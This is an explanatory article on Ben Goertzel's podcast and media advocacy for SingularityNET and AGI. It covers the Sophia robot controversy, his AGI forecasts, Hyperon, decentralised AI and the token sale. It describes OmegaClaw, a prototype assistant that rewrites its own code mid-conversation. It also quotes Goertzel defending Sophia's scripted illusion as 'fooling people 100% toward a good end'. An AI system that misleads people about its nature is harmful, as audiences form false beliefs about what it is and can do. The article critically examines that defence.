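# Ben Goertzel's podcast and media case for SingularityNET and AGI

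## Who is Ben Goertzel, and how did he bring SingularityNET to a wide public?

Ben Goertzel (born 1966) is an American computer scientist and entrepreneur known for his work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across as wide a range of tasks as a person can, including unfamiliar ones. He helped popularize the term. In 2017 he co-founded SingularityNET, a network where AI programs offer services to people and to each other. The network records identities and payments on a blockchain. For several years Goertzel was also chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong company that built the humanoid robot Sophia. Sophia often served as SingularityNET's public face in its early days.

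Goertzel told Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that his interest goes back to a book he bought for about a dollar in a New Jersey used bookstore around 1973. In the book, *The Prometheus Project* (1968), the physicist Gerald Feinberg argued that machines would be smarter than people within a few decades. Feinberg wanted the United Nations to put computers all over the world so that people could vote on what to do with such technology. Goertzel earned a doctorate in mathematics from Temple University in 1990, worked as a professor, and went into business in New York in the late 1990s, where his first AI company was Webmind.

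In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, the podcaster Jim Rutt credits Goertzel with coining "AGI". Goertzel made a smaller claim to Shapira, saying that his 2005 book *Artificial General Intelligence* "put that name on the map". OpenCog, open-source software that he largely designed and hopes will grow into an AGI, began in 2008. So did the annual AGI conferences, which he steers with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. According to the biography in Skeptic, he now leads the SingularityNET Foundation, the OpenCog Foundation and the AGI Society, which runs the conferences. He also plays keyboards in a band led by a robot.

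Goertzel became involved with the robots through David Hanson, a sculptor and roboticist he met at a futurist conference around 2007. Goertzel moved to Hong Kong in 2011 and introduced Hanson to investors there, whose money let Hanson bring his company to the city. Goertzel then led the company's software work for a few years, until blockchain took up his time and he and Hanson co-founded SingularityNET. They planned to connect the two ventures. In *Sophia is not AGI*, a Lex Fridman Podcast clip from a 2020 interview, Goertzel explained that many copies of Sophia would be among the user interfaces to a "CloudMind" spread across the network.

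### Some terms

Narrow AI is AI built or trained for particular tasks, such as recognising faces or playing chess, that does not generalise far beyond them. Goertzel told The Nomad Magazine that the work on Sophia was an attempt to combine several narrow abilities into something broader.

Researchers have not agreed on a line between narrow and general AI. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a response from Goertzel's AGI Society, compared the model against published tests and noted that Huang had specified no definition or threshold. One test was ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, so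 even results from a single benchmark can be disputed.

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers hold in identical copies, so no single company has to maintain it. New entries go in as blocks, each tied mathematically to the one before, which makes it very hard to rewrite an old entry unnoticed. A token is a tradable digital unit on such a ledger. Holders of SingularityNET's token can pay for AI services with it, vote on the network's affairs, or just speculate on its price.

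### Where he has made his case

Goertzel found his early audiences at technology conferences. The robot Sophia appeared on the main stage on the opening day of the 2017 Web Summit in Lisbon, a gathering of start-ups, investors and reporters. She was billed as "Chief Humanoid, Hanson Robotics & SingularityNET", according to a photograph caption published by Human Rights Watch. Goertzel also spoke at a Lisbon Web Summit. Yakowicz reported in *Meet Sophia*, for the business magazine Inc., that Goertzel promised humanlike robots would surpass human intelligence, free people from work, and help to end hunger, poverty and even death.

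Goertzel reached listeners with no special interest in AI or crypto through Joe Rogan's podcast. The podcast-directory entry *Dr. Ben Goertzel* (2018) dates the episode to 4 December 2018. Rogan and Goertzel discussed uploading minds, nanotechnology and the technological singularity, a point at which machines improve too fast for people to foresee what follows. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel on consensus-based AIs*, a blogger signing as marco estimated that Goertzel did 95% of the work in the conversation.

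Goertzel's interview with Lex Fridman, whose show has a large following among engineers and scientists, came out on 22 June 2020. The episode catalogue entry *Ben Goertzel* (2020) gives that date and an undated count of 561,000 views. The conversation lasted about four hours. The timed outline in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* lists 49 minutes on OpenCog, 26 on Sophia and 24 on SingularityNET. SingularityNET had a similarly small share of his later two-hour conversation with Shapira, where the network and its token filled about the last 15 minutes. In both interviews, listeners heard about SingularityNET as one part of a much longer discussion of AGI.

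Goertzel reached more technical listeners through Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast about AI research. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel* (2021), published on 11 August, he spent nearly two and a half hours discussing with three hosts what a mind consists of and why he thinks the right architecture matters more than imitating the brain. A copy of the video shows the figure 103,820, apparently its view count. He returned on 1 October 2024 for *Ben Goertzel on "Superintelligence"* (2024), which spent about an hour and a half on what might follow human-level AI. He also spoke at Web Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 2023 and reached a crypto audience at CoinDesk's Consensus conferences.

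Recently he has also spoken with people who think he is dangerously wrong, or at least worry that he might be. On 23 May 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, released *Facing Superintelligence* (2025), a 90-minute podcast episode with him. Liron Shapira, who expects AGI to go badly, had him on the show Doom Debates some time after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. On 14 September 2026 Goertzel published *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), which attacked an essay released two days earlier by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for the leading labs to slow down. In it, Goertzel counted himself among those in the field "since before it had that name".

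### What ran inside Sophia

Sophia the robot's fame peaked before most of these interviews. On 11 October 2017 it held a short conversation at the United Nations with the Deputy Secretary-General, Amina Mohammed. Two weeks later Saudi Arabia became the first country to make a robot a citizen (Korosec, 2017, *Saudi Arabia’s Newest Citizen Is a Robot*). Critics called the grant a publicity stunt, according to Wikipedia's *Sophia (robot)*. Within two days Fortune had published a commentary criticizing the spectacle, *We’re All Getting Played by Sophia the Robot* (Sharma and Cianciolo, 2017).

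Goertzel published an account of the software in H+ Magazine, an online magazine for futurists, right after the Saudi announcement. He restated it in 2018 on his own website. There, Goertzel listed three systems that operators had used to run the robot:

- A "timeline editor", which plays back speeches that people have written. Operators sometimes used it for interviews too, when the questions came in advance.
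- A chatbot, which picks from a large stock of template replies according to context and a limited understanding of what the other person said. Sometimes it fetches a reply from the internet or generates one at random from a statistical model.
- OpenCog, which adds some learning and reasoning and which was still mostly a research project.

He wrote that most public appearances used the first two. In Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*, he gave examples of both, such as a script for a speech at the United Nations and the chatbot for a talk with a journalist. He gave Quartz a slightly different division, with a research mode in place of OpenCog. In that mode, Sophia had no witty lines ready and could answer only plain questions, such as whether a door was open or shut.

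OpenCog's part was modest. At the 2016 AGI conference it drove some of Sophia's dialogue, largely with statistical models trained on Philip K. Dick's novels. That year it also let a related robot named Han work through simple syllogisms, though Goertzel called the logic trivial. In the 2018 post, he wrote that OpenCog had become a stable real-time control system for the robots only "as of the last few months". If so, it was probably not ready for that job in the autumn of 2017, when Sophia was in the news almost weekly.

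Goertzel described Sophia's design to Fridman as a "walking skeleton", a programmers' term for a system that has all its parts in simple form, so that a team can improve them one at a time. Sophia had parts for seeing, hearing and remembering. Computer vision recognised faces and noticed people entering or leaving a room. The dialogue software combined hand-written rules with neural networks and was designed to give conversations a beginning, middle and end. Glare disrupted the robot's vision. No speech recogniser of the time could cope with Hong Kong accents, so the robot often answered a garbled version of the question and "sounded stupid". Goertzel said that Sophia used a lot of AI but no AGI.

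He had also left Sophia's chatbot talking to one of Facebook's for a few weeks in 2020. Facebook's chatbot, a neural network, produced more varied and fluent sentences but rambled, while Sophia's chatbot repeated itself but stayed on topic for longer. He thought neither understood what it was talking about.

### LeCun's charge and Goertzel's answers

People saw more in the robot than that. Giulio Di Sturco, a photographer who worked at the Hanson laboratory, told National Geographic that Sophia learned to pose after three days. He could not say whether an engineer had changed the software or the robot had gone online to do research. Hanson Robotics encouraged some of this. Its website, written in the robot's voice, presents Sophia as partly a science-fiction character and partly "real science". On the Tonight Show, Hanson called the robot "basically alive". Thomas Riccio, the company's lead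 character writer, later conceded in *Sophia Robot* that the robot's celebrity "belied her reality".

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, criticized Business Insider on 4 January 2018 for running an interview with the robot Sophia. "This is to AI as prestidigitation is to real magic," he tweeted, suggesting the names "Potemkin AI" and "Wizard-of-Oz AI" and accusing the outlet of complicity in a scam. Three days later, a message on Sophia's Twitter account protested that "I do not pretend to be who I am not". LeCun attributed the message to the human puppeteers. GearBrain's *Sophia the robot is a scam and a 'bulls**t puppet'* reported that he went on to argue that the public was being deceived into thinking the robot had a mind of its own. "It's a puppet," he wrote, in a comment The Daily Dot also quoted.

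Goertzel replied through Business Insider that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence. This seems fair, judging by his own statements. The H+ article was already out when LeCun tweeted, and Goertzel described the software in much the same way from one interview to the next. But Hanson, who was chairman of SingularityNET by the time of LeCun's tweet, also spoke for the robot and had called it "basically alive". An article in a futurist webzine also reaches fewer people than the Tonight Show. Goertzel told Fridman that he had disagreed with some of what Hanson said and had pushed the company to be more open.

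He also answered that nothing at Facebook or Google was general intelligence either, and that LeCun was treating his own kind of narrow AI as real and Sophia's as fake. This answers part of the charge, because face recognition and neural dialogue are AI wherever they run, and a robot that uses them is more than a trick. It does not answer the complaint about deception, since Facebook was not presenting its systems to television audiences as a character with a passport. Goertzel also accused Facebook of using machine learning to push Russian fake news at everyone. That was an exaggeration, as Business Insider noted, and it would not have excused Sophia even if it had been accurate.

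Goertzel also replied that disclosure makes no difference. He recalled Hanson saying, "You can tell people exactly how it's working and they won't care", and he had come to agree. As an example, he described an earlier Hanson robot, modelled on Philip K. Dick, which a friend of his secretly operated from another room in Austin, Texas. Even after meeting the operator, some visitors insisted that they had been talking to Dick, and that his spirit had animated the man at the keyboard.

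It is a good story but weak evidence, because those visitors learned the truth only after the conversation had shaped their impression. A fair test would tell people first. Goertzel said that audiences also over-attributed consciousness to Sophia when he explained the software on stage beforehand, which is closer to that, but he offered no measurements. If he is right, publishing an explanation is not enough to correct the false impression, and the makers carry more responsibility for what they stage. In the 2018 post, he asked whether clear information online was sufficient or whether Sophia's creators had a duty to correct people more aggressively, but he set the question aside as one of several "somewhat peripheral transitional questions".

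By 2020 he was defending the illusion openly. "We are fooling people 100% toward a good end," he told Fridman. He argued that a feverish COVID patient might do better with a warm robotic face, and that affectionate contact with people might teach future AIs compassion. He allowed that the same face would be wrong on a door-to-door sales robot that cheated people out of their money. This standard is awkward for him, because National Geographic reported that Sophia appeared at press events where its creators promoted SingularityNET, and the network sold tokens to investors at the end of 2017. That does not make the sale a fraud, but it was a commercial use of the illusion, very different from comforting a patient.

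Goertzel also admitted to Fridman that Sophia would have annoyed him if he had not known Hanson, partly because funders might conclude that AGI already existed and stop paying people to build it, so he understood the harm that LeCun had in mind. He had told The Verge in November 2017, in an interview that Wikipedia quotes, that it was "not ideal" for people to credit the robot with human-level intelligence, but that a smiling robot face made them feel AGI might be near in a way that talk of logic engines never could. He wanted audiences to come away with that feeling. When Kate Gill of the news network Cheddar covered a software upgrade for Sophia and a plan to make it a citizen of Malta, she went straight on to his forecast that the robot would equal human beings in roughly five to ten years. Sophia was no evidence for that forecast, because it ran mostly on scripts and template replies.

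## When, and by what route, did he say AGI would arrive?

Goertzel has been predicting when human-level AGI will arrive for about twenty years. Around 2006 and 2007 he gave several talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". When Shapira suggested in 2026 that this had been a decade too early, Goertzel pointed to the second half of the title. He said humanity had not tried because the people who controlled the money saw no reason to until ChatGPT appeared.

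The condition was in the title from the start, so this is more than an excuse. But it made the forecast very hard to prove wrong, since there is no fixed measure of really trying. If serious effort began when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the ten years end in late 2032.

His recent forecasts have no such condition. In July 2023 he predicted AGI in three to seven years, or 2026 to 2030. In early 2024 he said three to eight years in an interview with Koetsier, *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, and defined AGI as a machine with the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day". Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027* reported the same range from his closing remarks at a summit in Panama City. In 2025, after the release of GPT-5, he adopted the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029 in Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*. He was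 briefly bolder in his own article, *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (2026), but had returned to 2029 when he spoke to Shapira in an episode that Play Podcasts dates to 19 May 2026.

| Date | Venue | Claim | Conditions and caveats | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2006–07 | Several talks | Ten years | "If we really, really try" | About 2016–17 |
| Early 2024 | Podcast with Koetsier | Three to eight years | None | 2027–2032 |
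| 1 March 2024 | Panama City summit (Live Science) | Three to eight years, most likely 2029 or 2030 | "Could be wrong"; might need a large quantum computer | 2027–2032 |
| 2025 | Podcast of Info-Tech Research Group | 2029, plus or minus two or three years | None | 2026–2032 |
| 26 January 2026 | Article by Goertzel | Best guess 2027–28; 2026 "possible, not probable" | Larger language models alone probably not enough | 2027–2028 |
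| 19 May 2026 | Podcast with Shapira | 2029, perhaps 2027, perhaps 2032 | None | 2027–2032 |

Goertzel's recent forecasts have put AGI fewer years away as time has passed, rather than always the same distance off. In March 2024 his most likely date was five or six years away, and in May 2026 it was about three. The end of his range has stayed at 2032 since early 2024. The exception is the January 2026 article, which made the date a year or two earlier before he moved it back. It is too early to know whether any of his forecasts since 2023 will turn out wrong.

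In Panama he gave three reasons for expecting AGI so soon: Kurzweil's extrapolations, the rapid improvement of language models, and his own work on Hyperon, the redesigned version of OpenCog. The first two overlap, because language models improved partly through the growth in computing power that Kurzweil plotted. Kurzweil's curves show only when a computer should match a brain's processing power, and he assumed that the software would catch up. Goertzel told Info-Tech Research Group that good speech recognition arrived about five years later than Kurzweil had expected. A delay of that length would put AGI in 2034, outside Goertzel's own margin.

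Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known how hard people would try. Goertzel answered that the curves already reflected how slowly money follows a new technology. He also recalled agreeing with Kurzweil's 2029 prediction when it came out in 2005. By that account, he held two forecasts at once, 2029 if people kept working as they were and about 2017 if they tried harder.

Goertzel now differs from the large labs more in how he expects people to build AGI than in when he expects it to arrive. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

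### Several kinds of AI, one memory

Goertzel wants to combine several kinds of AI program, because each is good at something that another does badly. He told Koetsier that neural networks were unreliable over long chains of reasoning, which logic programs handle well. Language models also tend to be derivative. Evolutionary programs seemed more creative to him. They mutate and recombine earlier solutions and keep the best, and he had used them to make music and images in the 1990s. He added that the brain also has many sub-networks with different designs, and that current neural networks model only a few of its regions.

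The programs share a memory called the Atomspace, which *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) describes as a large hypergraph. A hypergraph is a graph whose links can each join any number of points instead of just two, so a single link can hold a statement like "Ana gave Ben the book." Hyperon uses a metagraph, according to Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). Links in a metagraph can also join other links, which lets the system store statements about statements, such as how far to trust them.

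Every program reads from the Atomspace and writes its results back to it. The hope is that when one program gets stuck, another can work on the same data and help the first continue. Goertzel calls this cognitive synergy.

Suppose the memory holds millions of facts, including that Rex is a beagle, that beagles are dogs and that dogs can carry rabies. Someone asks whether Rex could carry rabies. A logic program can answer in two steps, by deducing first that Rex is a dog and then that he can carry rabies, but it has to search for the right facts to combine. With 1,000 possible moves at each step, there are a million two-step chains. Goertzel suggested to Koetsier that a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, could learn from the history of an AI's activity what deserves attention. If the transformer picks out the ten most promising moves at each step, the logic program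 has only 100 chains to check. The logic program then writes its answer into the Atomspace, and the transformer can learn from the success.

This only works if the transformer correctly predicts which facts the logic program needs. If it leaves out the fact that beagles are dogs, the program never finds the answer. Goertzel concedes that nobody has a full theory of general intelligence that could tell good designs from bad ones in advance, and he compares the work to testing aircraft in a wind tunnel.

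The computer scientist Richard Sutton has made a broader objection to designs of this kind, known as the "bitter lesson". In the history of AI, general methods that exploit more computing power have tended to beat systems built on people's ideas about how thinking works. Goertzel told Shapira that he agrees scale is necessary but denies that it is sufficient. He cited the leaked code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which wrapped the language model in 600,000 lines of what he called "neural-symbolic hackery". The leak is good evidence that a useful product needs a lot of software besides the model, but much weaker evidence that AGI needs logic and evolution at its core.

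### What OpenCog and Hyperon have shown

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces the project to programs Goertzel wrote in the early 1990s, which led to no practical applications. At Webmind he tried to build a mind from many cooperating agents spread across the internet, but the technology of the time was inadequate. The Novamente Cognition Engine, a more tightly organised system, came next, followed by OpenCog. Hyperon keeps most of OpenCog's theory but has largely new software, including MeTTa, a programming language in which programs can rewrite themselves as they run. The 2023 paper describes a system still in progress. In May 2026 Goertzel told Shapira that after three years of work the infrastructure for running Hyperon at scale "now basically works", and that his team was moving a couple of decades' worth of prototypes onto it.

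The public results have been small. OpenCog played a modest part in the Hanson robots. Goertzel also told Info-Tech Research Group about two projects shown at AGI conferences. His team's program used probabilistic logic to draw new hypotheses from a biology database, and other researchers used uncertain logic to steer a little robot. He said the conferences had almost no practical demonstrations five years earlier. He also said this research community had produced no "amazing product use cases" and that nobody had yet scaled up its methods.

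The most interesting recent demonstration is OmegaClaw, a prototype AI assistant that anyone can download from GitHub. Much of its ability comes from a standard language model, while an Atomspace records what it did and why, and what people told it. About 200 lines of MeTTa connect these parts. When a user asks it to improve its memory or reasoning, it rewrites its own code during the conversation. This sometimes breaks it, so it now tests changes on a copy first.

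Goertzel said that OmegaClaw was the first thing in his career to show far more capability than he thought he had put in. He conceded that the gain might not show up on benchmarks. His impression is therefore the main evidence, and it doesn't show how much of the gain came from Hyperon rather than the borrowed language model. A fair test would give the same model the same tasks twice, once with the Atomspace and once with an ordinary database. He also told Shapira that he expected to reach AGI before the big companies do, but these demonstrations give little reason to believe he will.

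### From "understands nothing" to "knowledge oracle"

In 2020 Goertzel said that GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, "understands nothing", and that making such models bigger would not make them understand. He made a more careful case after ChatGPT's release, in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), where he called language models "closed-scope" systems. They can do many of the things that have examples on the internet, which is far more than any one person can do, but they cannot go far beyond those examples. He credited the models with surprisingly good commonsense ethical reasoning, but faulted their creativity, multi-step reasoning and grasp of reality. He argued that gradual improvement would not bring them to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power, though they might form a significant part of an AGI system.

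A few months later he told Koetsier that transformers might make up about 20% of the final design. In August 2025 he wrote an essay about GPT-5 Pro, which he used for formatting papers and working through mathematical frameworks. TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it's still nowhere near real AGI* quotes his judgement that in open-ended cognition such models were "vastly inferior to a one year old human child". By May 2026 he spoke of language models more warmly than he had in 2020, calling one an "amazing knowledge oracle", but he still saw it as a component that could plug into a system with something else at its centre.

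The systems of late 2026 are hard to reconcile with the closed-scope argument. A model that could only rework material from the internet should do badly in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar environments, but according to the AGI Society, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

Mathematics is an even clearer case, because nobody can copy the solution to an open problem from the internet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems. In September OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society described it on 10 September. In January Goertzel had predicted that AI would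 contribute to famous unsolved problems, possibly including the Clay Millennium Prize problems, of which Navier–Stokes is one. Yet in May he still told Shapira that language models only recombine their training material "in a shallow way".

Goertzel could reply that none of these systems is just a bigger GPT-3. He told Info-Tech Research Group in 2025 that the best models were already more than language models, because developers had connected them to proof checkers, code interpreters and searchable memories. When OpenAI announced Astra, it mentioned reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being rewarded for success, as well as training on text. Memory also mattered. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the benchmark's standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and Astra did far better on the setup that preserved its reasoning.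 Goertzel's narrow claim of 2020 therefore survives, since OpenAI did not get from GPT-3 to Astra by increasing size alone.

The reply fails to defend the 2023 paper, because Goertzel wrote there that he also doubted hybrid systems in which a language model coordinated the other parts and dealt with the user. A chatbot that calls on a proof checker fits that description. He exempted designs with radically new elements, such as training a transformer together with a large knowledge graph, or replacing the standard learning algorithm. Reinforcement learning hardly counts as radically new, because OpenAI had already used it on the models behind ChatGPT. Most of the progress since then has come from the kind of system he expected to stall.

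Whether Astra understands anything depends on what "understand" means. Astra has a good deal of understanding if that means the ability to cope with situations that training did not cover. But if understanding requires knowledge grounded in one's own experience, as Goertzel argued in the GPT-5 Pro essay, no test score can show whether Astra has it.

His criticism of how models learn has held up better. Developers train a model, freeze it and release it, and anything it learns later is stored in notes and databases outside the network. Goertzel attributes this to backpropagation, the standard training method, whose scalable forms adjust the whole network at once. His team is working on an alternative called predictive coding, in which each artificial neuron can adjust independently, so a model could keep learning while people use it. He acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had made this work at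 a huge scale.

### The AGI Society on GPT-6 Astra

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) covered the model's September launch. "For me personally, I do think we're there," said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If Brockman is right, AGI arrived in a year Goertzel had called possible but not probable, and by a route he had advised against.

The AGI Society published its assessment on 10 September. Because there was no agreed test for AGI, it compared the evidence on Astra with a long list of proposed tests. These included Turing's imitation game, which tests for humanlike conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. The list also included a proposal by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage for ten very different tasks, with success on eight counting as strong evidence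 of generality.

The evidence was patchy. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society cited results from earlier GPT models instead of Astra. It found that some of the other proposed components of general intelligence had not been directly evaluated on Astra. It repeated ARC Prize's warning that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of AGI. It also declined to credit Astra with the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, reasoning that abilities spread across several AI systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them.

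That last point is a fair objection to a claim about a single model, but it is awkward for Goertzel, who expects AGI to come from many programs working together. The assessment has no individual byline, and although Goertzel leads the society, its findings are not necessarily his own.

His own forecasts have the same gap that the society found in Huang's and Brockman's statements. He told Info-Tech Research Group that AGI is an informal concept, meaning the ability to generalise beyond one's training roughly as well as people can. The Hyperon paper, which he co-wrote, quotes him as saying that a crisp definition is unnecessary. Without one, people could reach 2029 and still disagree about whether his forecast was right, though his attitude may be sensible for a researcher.

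### Jobs without AGI

In 2023 Goertzel said that AI could make 80% of jobs obsolete without AGI. He repeated the idea to Koetsier the next year, putting the figure at "80, 90, 95%", and admitted that he had not foreseen it. He used to think such a broad economic effect would require AGI. Then he saw that most paid work repeats what somebody has already done, so a system that learns from examples could take over much of it without inventing anything. For the same reason, he objected when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that a system able to do 95% of jobs might count as AGI, since it could have been trained to do every one of them.

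The forecast concerns what AI could do, so employment figures cannot settle it. Tests of practical work are more direct evidence. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's results for Astra as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These are high scores for tasks an AI does by itself, but a job consists of many tasks. If failures were independent, an AI with a 72.6% success rate would complete ten tasks in a row without a mistake only about 4% of the time. A person checking the work could catch many of the errors, but in that case the AI would make the worker faster without making the job obsolete. Axios cautioned at the launch that it remained to be seen how well Astra would handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors.

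Physical work is another difficulty. In January 2026 Goertzel expected that year's humanoid robots to fetch things, open doors and help with basic physical tasks, which is far less than a plumber or a nurse does. He also told Info-Tech Research Group that even human-level AGI would need some years to refit tractors, factories and buses. His argument about repetition may well hold for much of office work, but the AI of 2026 can't do 80% of all jobs.

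## Why does he say AGI should be decentralised?

Goertzel's case for decentralised AI starts from his view that AI doing practical work may grow into AGI, and that this work will shape the AGI's character. He calls AI decentralised when many independent parties run and govern it, with no single owner or controller.

Goertzel set out the whole argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020. The practical AI work he had in mind ranged from diagnosing diseases and driving cars to operating killer drones and spying on people for governments. An AGI that began in hospitals would learn different habits from one that began in surveillance, so whoever chooses the work influences what the AGI becomes. He complained that about half a dozen companies were hiring most people with AI doctorates.

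Goertzel did not blame Google's employees. He knew many of them and thought they wanted to do good, but a company answers to its shareholders whatever its staff want. His example was the DNA-testing company 23andMe, which licensed its customers' pooled genetic data exclusively to the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline. He would have preferred an open, decentralised repository. He thought states influence the people who work for them in much the same way. He had worked with US Army intelligence officers who were kind to his children and dogs but saw little wrong with some waterboarding.

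Goertzel called this kind of concentration "a greater risk to humanity from AI than rogue AGIs". In 2025 he told Info-Tech Research Group that he still worried most about a rich and powerful party building the smartest AGI to serve its own interests. But the two dangers overlap, since a company racing for profit might also be the most likely to build an AGI that nobody can control. A listener could therefore share his worry about companies without ranking it above the risk of rogue AGIs.

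Goertzel wants control of AGI spread as widely as possible. He told Fridman that a small group of wise rulers might do well for a while, but that the group would grow, factions would form and somebody would take a bribe. In *Creating Benevolent Decentralized AGI at SingularityNET*, a Web3 CMO Stories episode recorded at Web Summit in November 2025, he said that an evil government might offer even the most loving owners of an AGI a trillion dollars, or kidnappers might force them to hand over the code. He argued that millions of owners in every country would be harder to bribe or threaten.

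His favourite precedents are the internet and Linux, the free operating system. He told Fridman that some of the people in charge of Linux had faults, but the project did a lot of good, especially in poor countries, where it ran on cheap devices. Linux partly supports his case, because anyone may copy and change it, so no owner can take it away. But its creator, Linus Torvalds, and a hierarchy of maintainers still decide what goes into the official version, so Linux is better evidence for open code than for doing without people in charge.

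Goertzel wanted to put AI out "in a decentralized vein now", so that regulators would have to accept it as a fact. He compared this to music file-sharing, where Napster and BitTorrent let people swap songs before regulators had worked out a response. The precedent is mixed. Napster kept a central index of songs and shut down in 2001 after a court order. BitTorrent had no such index and survived, but most listeners ended up with subscription services run by a few large companies.

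### How one AI hires another

Suppose a developer in Addis Ababa has written a program that translates Amharic, and a news-summarising program in Lisbon needs an article translated. The developer puts the translator in a container, a package with everything it needs to run, and adds a small proxy program that deals with the network. She then registers the translator on the blockchain, which stores its identity and a description of what it can do.

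The summariser finds the translator through a peer-to-peer search, and the two programs exchange messages to agree on the job. The article travels over the ordinary internet, and the translator runs on the developer's own server. The summariser pays in tokens and can rate the result. The blockchain records the payment and any rating.

The AI itself does not run on the blockchain. Goertzel told Fridman that he would have loved to put the AI's operations there too, but on a standard blockchain many computers repeat every calculation to check it, which isn't practical for a large neural network as it is for a payment. Because the AI runs elsewhere, the ledger cannot show that the translation was accurate or that the developer kept no copy of the article, though it can show that nobody has altered a rating.

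Anyone can use the open protocol, the set of rules by which programs find and pay one another, just as anyone can put up a website. SingularityNET's official marketplace is one of the marketplaces that can run on the protocol, and the people who run it have to obey the law. Goertzel said that he could face arrest for doing business with Iran if he listed an Iranian's program there, but that Iranians could use the protocol to open their own marketplace, and somebody in Congo could buy from it. He saw such workarounds as a defence against bad regulation, though they would work just as well against good regulation.

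In 2020 Goertzel counted only 50 to 100 AIs on SingularityNET, too few for the society of cooperating minds he wanted. A later count is hard to find, and so is evidence that the AIs regularly hire one another. These gaps are serious because a marketplace is only worth joining if it has enough buyers and sellers.

### The token sale and his stake in it

A press release published by FinSMEs (2017) announced on 22 December that the public sale of SingularityNET's token had raised $36 million in under 60 seconds. Demand had reached $361 million, so the company capped individual contributions. The buyers were betting on a plan during a crypto boom, so the sale is weak evidence of demand for AI services. It did give Goertzel money for AGI research. He wrote on his own website, in *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, that he finally had "some significant funding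 behind my AGI visions".

Goertzel has a financial interest in the argument that AGI should be decentralised. CoinMarketCap lists the original allocation of SingularityNET's tokens as 50% for the sale, 20% for early developers and partners, 18% for the core team, 8% for the SingularityNET foundation and 4% for security bounties. At the average price buyers paid, the core team's share was worth about $13 million, and Goertzel led the team as chief executive. He also has an institutional interest, because organisations he leads stand to gain money, users and influence when he persuades people. He runs the foundation, and an announcement from the ASI Alliance, the wider group that SingularityNET joined in 2024, names him as the alliance's chief executive too.

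Goertzel held a version of this view long before he had a token to sell. At a meeting in Brussels in 2001, he and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen discussed a global society of AI minds. He is also open about promoting his own work, and told Fridman, "Of course, I'm gonna hawk my particular projects."

He has to be more careful with crypto audiences, because his listeners may own the token or be thinking of buying it. Even so, on Web3 CMO Stories he described the crypto world as "largely full of people trying to make short-term profits", and said that the mainstream technology world mostly sees blockchain as a way to make quick money. He expected better products to change people's minds.

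### The alliance, Ocean's exit and the theft

SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance in March 2024 with two other crypto projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. Ocean shares data over a blockchain, and Goertzel had told Fridman four years earlier that he wanted its data and SingularityNET's programs to work together. The partners agreed to merge their tokens. According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, holders of SingularityNET's token, by then called AGIX, could exchange it for Fetch.ai's token, FET, at a fixed rate. The exchange was optional, and some AGIX stayed in use.

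Ocean left the alliance in October 2025 and withdrew its directors immediately. According to Forkast's summary of Ocean's account, Fetch.ai had pressed Ocean to convert all the Ocean tokens in a treasury that Ocean regarded as belonging to an independent third party. Ocean also called the alliance's governance "administratively heavy, slow, and prioritizing show over practical product development". Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute this.

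Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of unauthorised transfers. Unchained reported data from the analytics firm Bubblemaps suggesting that Ocean had converted 661 million of its tokens into about 286 million FET. Nearly 270 million of those had gone to the Binance exchange or a private dealer by 14 October. Outsiders could trace the tokens on the blockchain, as its advocates promise, but the partners still could not agree on who had the right to move them.

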